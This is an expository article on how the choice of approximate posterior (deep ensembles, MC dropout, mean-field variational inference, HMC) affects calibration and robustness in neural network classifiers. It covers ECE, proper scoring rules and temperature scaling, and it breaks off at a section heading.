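# How the choice of approximate posterior affects calibration and robustness in deep learning

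## What calibration and an approximate posterior are

A neural network classifier takes an input and returns a probability for each class. Calibration is how closely those probabilities match how often the predictions are right. The posterior is a probability distribution over the network's possible weight settings, given the training data. Nobody can compute it exactly for a large network, so researchers use an approximate posterior instead. The choice of approximation can affect calibration because the predicted probabilities depend on which weight settings are used to make the prediction, and how many.

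### What would make a stated probability true

Suppose a classifier receives a medical scan and returns "tumour, 95%". The patient either has a tumour or does not, so a single outcome cannot confirm the figure. A single wrong answer is not evidence of a fault either, since one in twenty answers given at 95% should be wrong. The figure can be checked only over many predictions. If about 95 in 100 of the predictions given at 95% are correct, the classifier is calibrated at that level. An individual error may still do harm. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, point out that a confident error gives false assurance and may go unquestioned, whereas a visibly uncertain output would let a person step in.

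Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, gave the definition that most later work uses. Call the probability of the predicted class the confidence. Perfect calibration then means

P(prediction is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

No real network meets this exactly. A finite test set also cannot determine the left-hand side exactly, because confidence is continuous and few predictions share exactly the same value. Practical scores therefore group predictions of similar confidence into bins. The most common score, expected calibration error (ECE), is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins.

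A classifier is over-confident when its confidence exceeds its accuracy, for example when it states 95% confidence but is right 80% of the time. It is under-confident when the reverse is true. Guo and colleagues made over-confidence the standard complaint about deep learning. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, they compared a 5-layer LeNet, a design from 1998, with a 110-layer ResNet from 2016. The LeNet's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its confidence was much higher than its accuracy. They attribute this to the training loss. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can still lower the loss by pushing the probabilities of the predicted classes closer to 1. In one of their runs, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the network was overfitting its probabilities.

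That complaint no longer applies to all networks. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) found that the newest image classifiers at the time, especially those without convolutions, were among the best calibrated. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) tested still newer image models and found them under-confident on familiar data. ConvNeXt reached 86.2% accuracy on the ImageNet benchmark with an ECE of 0.094, while an older Vision Transformer had 81.8% accuracy and an ECE of 0.038. A method that only makes probabilities less extreme would therefore have improved the ResNet's calibration but would worsen ConvNeXt's on the same kind of data.

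A classifier can also be calibrated without being useful. If two classes are equally common, a classifier that returns 50% for every input is perfectly calibrated but can't tell the classes apart. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) describes a set of predictions as calibrated if the probabilities add up to the number of events that occur. Calibration in this sense lets a user predict how many events to expect, but not which ones.

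Höltgen thinks every probability, including this patient's, is the output of a prediction method, meaning a choice of what to record about a case and a rule for turning that record into a number. Doctors told the actor Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, presumably based on how often women with a particular genetic mutation develop it. Doctors who used a different category could have arrived at a different number. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) illustrates it with a woman named Alice, whose chance of dying within twelve months could be the death rate of any of the many groups she belongs to. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) extends the problem to calibration within groups, which does not by itself determine the probability for any one member.

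Calibration can be measured objectively on a given set of cases by counting how often outcomes occur and comparing those frequencies with the predicted probabilities. The result applies only to that set, so a model that is well calibrated on last year's scans from one hospital may not be well calibrated on this year's scans from another.

### From one network to a model average

A network's output depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Even a modest image classifier has millions of them. Ordinary training produces one setting of the weights, but the data rarely single out one setting. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, stress that many settings explain the same training data well but represent different hypotheses about it, which can give different answers on new inputs. A prediction from only one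 setting leaves out the uncertainty due to this possible disagreement.

The Bayesian approach keeps all the settings and weights them by plausibility. It starts from a prior, p(w), a probability distribution over the weights w before any data come in. A common choice is a bell curve around zero for each weight. The likelihood, p(D | w), is the probability that a network with weights w gives to the observed training data D. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior:

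p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

The denominator, p(D), is called the evidence. It makes the posterior sum to one over all possible weights.

To predict the label y of a new input x, take the probabilities from every possible network and average them, giving each network the weight that the posterior assigns to it:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

This is the model average. In practice, researchers estimate the integral by drawing S settings w₁, …, w_S from the posterior, running the input through each network and averaging the outputs.

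p(y | x, D) ≈ (1/S) · [ p(y | x, w₁) + … + p(y | x, w_S) ]

How much averaging changes the predictions depends on the shape of the posterior. If it has one sharp peak, and the networks near the peak all give similar predictions, then a single network predicts nearly as well as the average. Wilson and Izmailov treat ordinary training as the crudest case of Bayesian inference, with all the belief on a single setting of the weights. They argue that averaging helps most when the data leave the weights badly underdetermined, as they normally do in a large network.

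Even an exact posterior can be miscalibrated. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) notes that an optimal Bayesian decision is optimal according to the model's own beliefs, which need not match reality. With a poor prior or an unsuitable network design, predictions to which the exact posterior assigns 95% probability might come true only 80% of the time. Calibration therefore has to be checked against outcomes, even when the probabilities come from a principled method.

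### Why every practical method uses a substitute

The exact posterior is hard to compute because of the denominator in Bayes' rule, called the evidence. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) explains that the evidence is an integral over all possible weight configurations, which has no closed form for a neural network. Approximating the integral on a grid is also infeasible. ResNet-18, a small network by current standards, has about 11.2 million parameters, so a grid with only ten values for each would contain about 10 to the power of 11.2 million points, and each point would need a pass through the training data.

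Some methods avoid computing the denominator of Bayes' rule. Markov chain sampling needs only the numerator to move through the space of weights so that, in the long run, it visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. It produces a finite set of weight settings, which represent the posterior well only if the chain has reached enough of the posterior's many separate regions. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), who are among the most optimistic about sampling, argue in *Position* that, from a good starting point, it now takes roughly as long as the initial training, and that the field should move towards it. They also acknowledge that current applications typically involve only millions of parameters. The largest experiment they tabulate sampled 218 million of the 8 billion parameters of the language model Llama 3.

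Every practical method therefore replaces p(w | D) with a simpler distribution, q(w), called the approximate posterior. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues, 2025) describes two steps: replace the posterior with q, then estimate the model average from a finite number of draws from q. More draws reduce the sampling error in the second step, but they can't correct the error from a q that leaves out plausible networks, because the estimate converges to the average under q, not the average under the true posterior.

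The two most widely used substitutes for the exact posterior are deep ensembles and MC dropout. A deep ensemble trains K networks of the same design from different random starts and averages their predicted probabilities. MC dropout uses a single network and averages its predictions over several passes, with dropout randomly switching off units in each pass. Dropout is normally used only during training.

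### Two sources of doubt

A model may predict 50% because the data are noisy or because it is unclear which weights are right. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) supplied the terms the field adopted for these two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the observations. For example, a scan may be too blurred to support any diagnosis, even if the right model were known. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing which weights are right, and Kendall and Gal define it as uncertainty that enough data can remove.

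The usual way to tell them apart works on entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. For class probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is minus the sum of each p times its logarithm. It is zero when one class has all the probability. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and an even split between two classes has an entropy of about 0.69 nats. For several networks, the members of an ensemble or the passes of MC dropout, the decomposition is

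entropy of the average = average entropy of the members + disagreement

The left-hand side is the total uncertainty. The average member entropy represents the aleatoric part, because it is the uncertainty that remains once a particular network is fixed. Disagreement is the total minus this average, and it represents the epistemic part. In the full Bayesian version, disagreement equals the mutual information between the label and the weights, which is how much learning the label would reveal, on average, about which weights are right.

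Take two members and two classes. The table gives the probability that each member assigns to class A, and the entropies in nats.

| Member 1 | Member 2 | Average | Total entropy | Average member entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.64 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.02 |

A calibration score uses only the average prediction, which is 0.50 in every row, so it cannot distinguish the rows. In the top row, both members predict 0.50 and the disagreement is zero. In the middle row, the members predict opposite classes with near certainty, so almost all of the uncertainty (0.637 nats before rounding) is epistemic. A user might accept the ambiguity in the top row but look for more data in the middle row.

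The bottom row shows a weakness: the members favour opposite classes, yet the disagreement is only 0.02 nats because each spreads its probability widely. In their survey, Gillis and Trappenberg describe how members can genuinely differ and still produce a low score if their individual predictions are diffuse. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026), which calls the entropy decomposition the most widely used one, lists further objections, including that the epistemic term does not reach its maximum under complete ignorance and that existing estimators fall to near-random performance once the data contain a non-trivial amount of noise.

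The data alone do not determine which uncertainty is aleatoric and which is epistemic. Gillis and Trappenberg call the decomposition a modelling convention, since the same variability may count as either, depending on the chosen model class and the features it receives. For example, the outcome of a roulette spin is pure noise under a model that specifies only that the wheel is fair. But some of that seemingly irreducible noise is ignorance about the spin. Höltgen recalls that Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that predicted roulette better than chance, and used it successfully in casinos in the 1960s.

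Young (2026) proved in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that the mutual-information measure can contradict the definition of epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty that more data can reduce. The proof uses an example with two types of input, A and B. A single hidden coin flip sets the label of every type B input. The training data contain only type A inputs, each labelled by a separate coin flip that is independent of the hidden one. For a type B input, the ideal Bayesian model has 0.69 nats of uncertainty, all of which the measure classes as epistemic. Even a million more type A examples would not reduce this uncertainty, but one type B example would remove it. Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data can reduce and a part that only data from a different source can reduce.

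Young also shows that disagreement between the trained networks in an ensemble need not track the epistemic term at all. In one training regime the disagreement falls to zero while the true uncertainty stays positive, and in another it equals the noise from the random initializations, on a scale set by a training parameter. Bickford Smith and colleagues had already concluded that the entropy terms only estimate, sometimes very inaccurately, what uncertainty would remain or disappear with unlimited data. The decomposition is still useful for ranking inputs, but its usefulness for a given method and task has to be tested.

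### What robustness covers

A model that is calibrated on familiar inputs may not be calibrated on unfamiliar ones. Researchers use the word "robustness" for at least three different situations, and a method can do well in one and badly in another.

Often the input is corrupted or shifted but still belongs to a known class, as when a scan comes from a different machine or a photograph is out of focus. Hekler and colleagues tested this with 19 kinds of image corruption at five levels of severity, and with newly collected photographs. Because each input still has a correct class, researchers can still measure accuracy and calibration as the shift grows.

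When an input belongs to none of the classes a network was trained on, every class the network can predict is wrong, so its confidence should be low. In one common test, researchers train a network on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of animals and vehicles, and then give it photographs of house numbers. They check whether an uncertainty score, such as total entropy or disagreement, is reliably higher for the house numbers than for the animals and vehicles, so that a system can use it to set the house numbers aside.

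Finally, an attacker may alter an input to produce a wrong answer, typically by changing an image too slightly for a person to notice. The frequencies used to measure calibration on ordinary inputs then no longer apply, because the attacker chooses the inputs and can search for ones on which the network is both wrong and confident. An ensemble or a dropout average offers protection only if the attacker cannot find an input that misleads most of its members at once.

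## Measuring calibration before comparing methods

Whether an ensemble or MC dropout looks better can depend on how their probabilities are scored, because the common scores do not all measure the same thing. Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, trained several kinds of network to predict a number and its variance from tabular data. On the California dataset, a deep ensemble had the best negative log-likelihood (NLL), which scores the whole predicted distribution. A single network had the best calibration, meaning that its prediction intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. All the models overstated their uncertainty on this dataset, and disagreement among the ensemble's members added to the ensemble's overstatement.

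### Reliability diagrams and ECE

A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. Guo and colleagues divide the range from 0 to 1 into M bins of equal width and sort the predictions into them by confidence. For each bin B_m they compute acc(B_m), the share of its predictions that are right, and conf(B_m), their average confidence. If the classifier is calibrated, accuracy and confidence agree in every bin, apart from random variation, and the points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate over-confidence, and points above it indicate under-confidence. The diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds, so a histogram of the confidences usually accompanies it.

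ECE reduces the diagram to one number by averaging the gaps, with each bin weighted by its share of the n predictions:

ECE = Σₘ (|B_m| / n) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

Suppose a classifier that chooses between two classes makes 100 predictions. It gives 60 of them a confidence of 0.95, and 48 of those are right, an accuracy of 0.80. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 0.65, and 26 are right, which is exactly 0.65. Then

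ECE = 0.6 × |0.80 − 0.95| + 0.4 × |0.65 − 0.65| = 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09

ECE uses absolute gaps, so it doesn't show whether a classifier is over-confident or under-confident. If the classifier had assigned a confidence of 0.80 to each of the first 60 predictions and 57 were correct, its ECE would also be 0.09, but its probabilities would need to be more extreme rather than less. Average confidence minus accuracy does show the direction, since it is +0.09 for the over-confident classifier and −0.09 for the under-confident one.

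The choice of bins affects the measured calibration error. Wide bins can hide errors because over-confident and under-confident predictions in the same bin cancel, while narrow bins add spurious error because the accuracy of a small group varies by chance. For example, if a perfectly calibrated classifier with all its confidences close to 0.8 is tested on 10,000 inputs divided equally among the bins, chance alone gives it an ECE of about 0.01 with 15 bins, 0.03 with 100 and 0.07 with 500.

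This would matter less if the inflation were the same for every model. Minderer and colleagues show that it is not. For the squared gap in a bin of nᵢ predictions, the bias is

(1 / nᵢ) · (Var[A] + Var[C] − 2 Cov[C, A])

where A is 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one, and C is the confidence. More accurate models tend to have a smaller Var[A] and a larger covariance, so their ECE is less inflated. In one family of ResNets, the more accurate models looked better or worse calibrated depending on the number of bins.

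ECE can also measure little besides accuracy. *When Seeing Is Not Enough* (2026), a benchmark for models that process images and text, found a rank correlation of −0.96 between ECE and accuracy, so it relied mainly on calibration plots.

Apart from sampling error, ECE also gives a perfect score to a useless classifier that always predicts the overall frequency of each class. Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, raise a version of this objection and add that ECE checks only the probability of the predicted class, although some uses need the others too. They also tested a variant that covers all classes and puts the same number of predictions in each bin, but its ranking of ensembling methods still changed with the number of bins and the threshold below which it ignores probabilities.

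### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is proper if stating the true probability gives the best expected score. Squared error is an example. If an event has probability q and the forecast is p, the expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

which is lowest at p = q. Absolute error is not proper. With q = 0.8 its expected value is 0.8 − 0.6p, which is lowest at p = 1, so it rewards exaggeration.

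The Brier score is the squared error added up over the classes and averaged over the predictions:

Brier = (1/n) Σᵢ Σ_c (p(c | xᵢ) − 1[yᵢ = c])²

The term 1[yᵢ = c] is 1 if c is the true class and 0 otherwise. Blørstad and colleagues use this form, which runs from 0 to 2. Ashukha and colleagues also divide by the number of classes, so on CIFAR-10 the same predictions get one-tenth the score.

NLL uses only the probability given to the true class:

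NLL = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Like the Brier score, negative log-likelihood (NLL) is a proper scoring rule, but it penalizes confident errors much more heavily. If a classifier gives the true class a probability of 0.0001, the prediction has an NLL of 9.2, while its Brier score can't exceed 2. A single such error in 100 predictions adds 0.09 to the average NLL. Whether that is a flaw depends on how much harm a confident error would do in use.

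Neither score measures calibration alone. The Brier score splits into parts that make this visible. Treat each confidence as a forecast of the event "this prediction is right", and group the predictions by confidence. Let p_k be the confidence in group k, o_k its accuracy, n_k its size and o the overall accuracy. Then

Brier = Σ (n_k/n)(p_k − o_k)² − Σ (n_k/n)(o_k − o)² + o(1 − o)

The first term, called reliability, is the calibration error, and lower is better. The next, resolution, is subtracted, because it rewards a classifier for separating predictions that are likely to be right from those that are not. The last, called uncertainty, here depends only on overall accuracy. For the 100 predictions above, with an overall accuracy of 0.74, the sum is

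0.0135 − 0.0054 + 0.1924 = 0.2005

(With two classes, the score summed over both is twice this.) Miscalibration worsens the classifier's score more than separating its predictions improves it. If the classifier had predicted 0.74 every time, it would have scored 0.1924.

Accuracy can also outweigh calibration in the NLL. A two-class classifier that always predicts with 0.70 confidence and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated and has an NLL of 0.61. One that always predicts with 0.99 confidence and is right 95% of the time has an ECE of 0.04 but an NLL of only 0.24. Most users would prefer the second classifier, but its better NLL is not evidence of better calibration. In the experiments of Ashukha and colleagues, log-likelihood and accuracy had a correlation above 0.86. To account for accuracy, Minderer and colleagues fit a straight line that predicts each model's NLL or Brier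 score from its classification error, then compare the residuals.

### Over-confidence and temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues also varied one design choice at a time in the 2017 experiments that started the complaint about over-confidence. Calibration got worse with more layers, wider layers, batch normalization (a step that rescales the signals inside a network) and less weight decay (a penalty on large weights). They did not claim to have established causes. Most of their networks had an ECE between 4% and 10%, and the 110-layer ResNet reached 16.5% on CIFAR-100.

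Their remedy was temperature scaling. A classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one positive number T first:

p = softmax(z / T)

A T above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme, and a T below 1 does the opposite. The network's weights stay fixed, and T is set to the value that gives the lowest NLL on held-out data. Changing T does not change which class has the highest logit, so accuracy stays the same. On CIFAR-100, this cut the ResNet's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. A more flexible correction, which applies a full matrix to the logits, raised the ECE to 25.5% because its roughly 10,000 parameters overfitted the small held-out set.

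A single temperature cannot correct every kind of miscalibration, though. For the 100 predictions above, the temperature with the lowest NLL is about 2.03. It lowers the over-confident 0.95 to 0.81, close to the true 0.80, but it also lowers the already correct 0.65 to 0.58. The table compares the result with two other sets of confidences for the same predictions.

| Stated confidences | ECE | NLL | Brier (for "prediction is right") |
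|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 0.95 and 0.65 | 0.090 | 0.643 | 0.2005 |
| After temperature scaling: 0.81 and 0.58 | 0.036 | 0.564 | 0.189 |
| Always 0.74 | 0 | 0.573 | 0.192 |
| Actual accuracies: 0.80 and 0.65 | 0 | 0.559 | 0.187 |

ECE is perfect for both the constant 0.74 and the actual accuracies, so it ranks the constant above the temperature-scaled classifier. NLL and Brier score rank the actual accuracies first and the temperature-scaled classifier second.

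Minderer and colleagues compared 180 image models from 16 families to find out why newer models were better calibrated. Within most families, larger models were still somewhat worse calibrated, as in 2017. The differences between families were larger, and neither model size nor pretraining explained them. Increasing one ResNet's pretraining data from 1.3 million to 300 million images left its ECE after temperature scaling at about 0.018. They suspect that architecture matters most.

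Hekler and colleagues found recent image models under-confident on ImageNet, but they add that results on ordinary photographs may not carry over to medical images. On four sets of medical images, convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers, regardless of model generation. Post-hoc corrections such as temperature scaling worked about as well on skin images as on photographs but helped less on breast, retina and chest images.

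A language model's calibration depends heavily on its training stage. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled several answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning and used the largest group's share of the answers as the confidence. Models that had only been pretrained were well calibrated by this measure if they answered directly. Models were no longer well calibrated after instruction tuning with reinforcement learning, or when they reasoned step by step before answering.

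The effect of reasoning on calibration also depends on how one measures confidence. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tested models that handle both images and text. Reasoning usually worsened the ECE of the softmax probability, in one case from 0.047 to 0.200, but it improved the ECE of agreement between sampled answers in all 16 comparisons.

### Giving each method its own temperature

Two methods can differ in calibration simply because training left one at a worse temperature, a difference that is very easy to remove. Ashukha and colleagues therefore argue that log-likelihoods are comparable only after fitting a separate temperature for each method, and warn that comparisons at other temperatures can rank the methods arbitrarily.

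In Hekler and colleagues' results on ImageNet, ConvNeXt had a higher ECE than the Vision Transformer before temperature scaling but a lower one after it. Scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE from 0.094 to 0.016 and the Vision Transformer's from 0.038 to 0.021. ConvNeXt's larger initial error was mostly uniform underconfidence, which a single temperature parameter can correct.

Ensembles also need temperature scaling before they are compared. Ashukha and colleagues tested deep ensembles on ImageNet with test-time augmentation, in which each member receives a differently cropped or flipped copy of the image. Without temperature scaling, augmentation made the log-likelihood worse. With temperature scaling, augmentation lowered the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a 50-network ensemble from 0.788 to 0.739 and its error from 20.6% to 19.4%. Augmentation had improved the predictions but made their confidence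 less well calibrated, which temperature scaling corrected. A later section discusses how to fit a temperature to an average of several members.

Fitting temperatures also shrinks some reported advantages of Bayesian methods. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Ashukha and colleagues found that a single ordinary network with a fitted temperature matched MC dropout and two other approximate posteriors in most cases on three of the four architectures they tried. Much of the apparent benefit of representing uncertainty about the weights came from less extreme probabilities, though deep ensembles kept their lead after temperatures were fitted.

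Reporting the uncorrected scores can also be useful. Some users have no held-out labels for fitting a temperature, and a temperature fitted on in-distribution data can do harm under distribution shift. These users benefit from a model that is well calibrated straight out of training. But if a paper reports only uncorrected scores, readers can't tell whether a compute-intensive method beats a single network with one extra parameter, the temperature.

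### Calibration and ranking

Many systems use uncertainty scores only to decide which inputs to set aside. For that purpose, only the order of the scores matters.

The usual score for detecting unfamiliar inputs is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. As the threshold on the uncertainty score varies, the curve plots the share of unfamiliar inputs flagged against the share of familiar inputs flagged by mistake. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A network trained on animals and vehicles could give every animal and vehicle a confidence above 0.98 and every photograph of a house number a confidence of 0.97. Its AUROC would be 1, even though 0.97 is far too high a confidence for a house number.

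Researchers evaluate abstention with a risk-coverage curve. They sort the predictions by uncertainty, keep only the least uncertain ones, and plot the error rate among those (risk) against the share they keep (coverage).

Confidence scores can get better at ranking correct predictions above wrong ones while their calibration gets worse. Suppose two methods choose the same class for each of 100 inputs and are right on 80. Method A assigns a confidence of 0.80 to every prediction. Method B assigns 0.99 to 50 predictions, of which 48 (96%) are right, and 0.90 to the other 50, of which 32 (64%) are right.

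| | ECE | AUROC for detecting errors | Risk at 50% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0 | 0.50 | 20% |
| Method B | 0.145 | 0.75 | 4% |

Method A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't rank the answers, so it can't help a user decide which ones to check. Method B is badly over-confident, but a user who checks only the less confident half of its answers will find 18 of the 20 errors. Temperature scaling could make B's probabilities less extreme, but it could not give A a ranking.

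The AUROCs in this table are comparable only because the two methods make the same errors. Methods usually make different errors, and Ashukha and colleagues point out that AUROC for detecting errors then tests each method on a different problem. A method that makes many obvious mistakes can score well by catching them. The comparison is fair for detecting unfamiliar inputs, since the same images count as unfamiliar for every method. Ashukha and colleagues also advise against comparing accuracy above a fixed confidence threshold, because a method with more extreme probabilities keeps more predictions. Comparing at equal coverage avoids most of this problem.

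Calibration can matter less than accuracy even when a model is allowed to abstain. Minderer and colleagues compared two ResNets, one with a classification error lower by 0.08 and the other with an ECE lower by 0.009. Under a simple scheme with fixed penalties for errors and abstentions, the more accurate model had the lower total penalty at every abstention rate up to 70%.

### A minimum protocol

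A comparison of approximate posteriors that avoids these problems needs at least the following.

1. Separate data for training, for choosing settings such as the dropout rate, for fitting the temperature and for the final test. Guo and colleagues let one held-out set serve for both settings and temperature, which is acceptable if data are scarce. For temperature, Minderer and colleagues set aside 20% of the ImageNet validation images and Hekler and colleagues 10%. If there is only a training set and a test set, Ashukha and colleagues split the test set in half at random, fit the temperature on each half and score the other, and average over five such splits.

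2. Several training runs from different random seeds, with the spread reported next to the mean. Blørstad and colleagues used five. For a deep ensemble this means five whole ensembles, not one ensemble with five members. Repeated splits of the test set are no substitute, since they leave out the variation between training runs.

3. Accuracy, NLL and Brier score, before and after each method has had its own temperature fitted. ECE belongs beside them, with the number and type of bins, a check at another number of bins, the signed gap and a reliability diagram. If the system will set inputs aside, add risk-coverage curves for abstention and AUROC for unfamiliar inputs.

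4. A shifted test set that plays no part in training, in choosing settings or in fitting the temperature. If it consists of altered copies of ordinary test images, the copies of images used to fit the temperature have to come out, as Hekler and colleagues made sure. For tabular data, Blørstad and colleagues chose two important features and moved the cases with the most extreme 2.5% of values, at one end of the range, from training to test. On the ordinary California test set, all their methods had a typical prediction error of about 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. On the shifted set the error rose to about 0.18 for the deep ensemble and to about 0.54 for MC dropout and the single network.

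## Choosing a family of approximate posterior

Families of approximate posterior differ mainly in the shapes they allow the posterior to take. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt and colleagues, 2019) identifies two requirements. The family must contain a good approximation to the true posterior, and the fitting method must find it. A better optimizer can help find a good approximation only if the family contains one.

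Apart from dropout and ensembles, most families are Gaussian. A Gaussian over the weights has a mean for each weight and a covariance matrix, which records how much each weight varies and how it varies with every other weight. For the 11.2 million weights of ResNet-18, the matrix would hold about 63 trillion distinct numbers, or about 250 terabytes at four bytes each. Practical Gaussian methods therefore discard most of the covariance matrix and differ in which parts they keep.

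### HMC as the reference

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) is a Markov chain method that assumes no shape for the posterior and samples it exactly if it runs long enough. It treats the current weights as the position of a ball on a surface whose height is the negative log posterior. Each step gives the ball a random push, uses gradients to simulate its roll, and then accepts or rejects the end point by a rule that corrects for simulation errors. The gradients let the chain travel far without landing on implausible weights.

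HMC is slow because it computes a gradient over the whole training set at every small step of every trajectory. Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020), in *Liberty or Depth*, ran it on networks of only about 1,000 weights, and each point in their plots took over 2.5 million evaluations of the model. Foong, Burt and colleagues used it only on networks with one or two hidden layers of 50 units, because they could not be sure that it had converged on larger ones.

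In regression, a Gaussian process can serve as a second reference. It is a distribution over functions for which exact formulas exist, and a Bayesian network's posterior approaches it as the hidden layers grow wider. Researchers can check methods that need less compute against both references.

### Mean-field variational inference

Variational inference turns the search for q(w) into ordinary optimization. It measures the mismatch between q and the posterior by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only if the two are identical:

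KL(q ‖ p(w | D)) = ∫ q(w) log [ q(w) / p(w | D) ] dw

This contains the posterior, which nobody can compute. Substituting Bayes' rule gives

log p(D) = ELBO(q) + KL(q ‖ p(w | D))

ELBO(q) = E_q[log p(D | w)] − KL(q ‖ p(w))

The left-hand side, log p(D), does not depend on q, so raising the ELBO lowers the mismatch by the same amount. A KL divergence is never negative, so the ELBO can't exceed the log of the evidence, which is why it is called the evidence lower bound. Its first term rewards weights that fit the data, and its second penalizes a q that is far from the prior.

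The mean-field approximation gives each weight its own Gaussian, with mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ, independent of the others. Each training step draws wᵢ = μᵢ + σᵢεᵢ, where εᵢ is standard normal noise, and adjusts μᵢ and σᵢ by gradient descent. Gillis and Trappenberg note that the approximation doubles the number of learnable parameters and slows both training and prediction. It still requires much less storage than a full covariance. For a layer with K inputs and K outputs, which has K² weights, mean-field inference stores 2K² numbers, while a full covariance needs on the order of K⁴.

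Mean-field inference cannot represent how weights compensate for one another. Suppose the training data determine the sum of two weights almost exactly but only weakly constrain their difference. Let the exact posterior be a Gaussian in which each weight has variance 1 and their correlation is −0.99. The sum then has variance 0.02 and the difference 3.98. The mean-field Gaussian with the highest ELBO gives each weight a variance of 1 − 0.99² ≈ 0.02, so the sum and the difference both have variance 0.04. It has to be narrow in every direction to keep the variance of the sum small. For a new input whose output equals the difference, the standard deviation of the output is 0.2 under the mean-field Gaussian and 2.0 under the exact posterior.

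Mean-field inference remains in use. Xu, Arias-Londoño and Godino-Llorente (2026) used it in *Confidence—Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis* to build classifiers for pneumonia, diabetic eye disease and skin lesions. They preferred it to MC dropout because it learns a separate spread for each weight. But they list its calibration failures, including over-confidence on unfamiliar inputs, and conclude that the ELBO alone does not produce calibrated predictions. Their system adds a training penalty for confident errors and uncertain correct answers, then applies a correction with two temperatures.

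### The gap between two regions of data

When the training inputs form two separate clusters, a good model should be confident near each cluster and less confident between them. Foong, Burt and colleagues proved that a shallow mean-field network sometimes cannot do this, no matter how it is fitted.

Their theorem concerns a fully connected network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output max(0, a) for an input a, and a single real-valued output f(x). All its weights and biases have independent Gaussian distributions. Let r be a point on the line segment between two inputs p and q, and let one of these conditions hold:

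- the segment passes through the origin, and r is closer to the origin than both p and q are;
- the segment crosses a plane x_d = 0 at a right angle, where x_d is one coordinate of the input, and r is closer to that plane than both p and q are.

Then

Var[f(r)] ≤ Var[f(p)] + Var[f(q)]

If the standard deviation is 0.1 at both p and q, it can be at most 0.14 at r. The theorem covers only these segments, though Foong and colleagues saw similar behaviour on lines between random points. The bound follows from the family alone, so it holds for any prior or optimizer.

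The simplest version of the proof holds the first layer fixed. Let aᵢ(x) be the input to hidden unit i, wᵢ its output weight and b the output bias. Independence then makes the variances add up:

Var[f(x)] = Σᵢ Var[wᵢ] · max(0, aᵢ(x))² + Var[b]

Each aᵢ(x) is a linear function of x plus a constant, so each term in the sum is convex: along any line it is flat or curves upwards. A sum of such terms cannot have a hump in the middle. If the output weights were correlated, the formula would gain covariance terms, and negative ones could cancel the variance near the data while leaving it in the gap. Randomness in the first layer adds another term that obeys weaker limits, which is why the theorem has a sum on the right and applies only to certain segments. (A related limit holds for MC dropout, which the next section takes up.)

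Foong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, observe that for a set of functions to pass through both clusters and still spread out between them, a change in one weight must come with compensating changes in others. When the weights are independent, any variation large enough to matter in the gap also worsens the fit at the clusters.

In a regression problem with two clusters of data, mean-field inference was as confident between the clusters as at them. The exact posterior does not have this defect. HMC and the Gaussian process gave nearly identical answers, with much more uncertainty between the clusters than at them.

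In active learning, which uses a model's uncertainty to choose the next examples to label, this can give worse results than choosing at random. Foong, Burt and colleagues started with five labelled examples from a 14-feature naval propulsion dataset and added the most uncertain remaining example 50 times. With the Gaussian process, the test error was 0.04, compared with 0.12 when they picked examples at random. With a one-hidden-layer mean-field network, it was 0.94, compared with 0.15 for random picks. Always predicting the average would give an error of about 1. None of the examples selected using the network's uncertainty came from the clusters nearest the centre of the data.

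### Whether depth removes the limit

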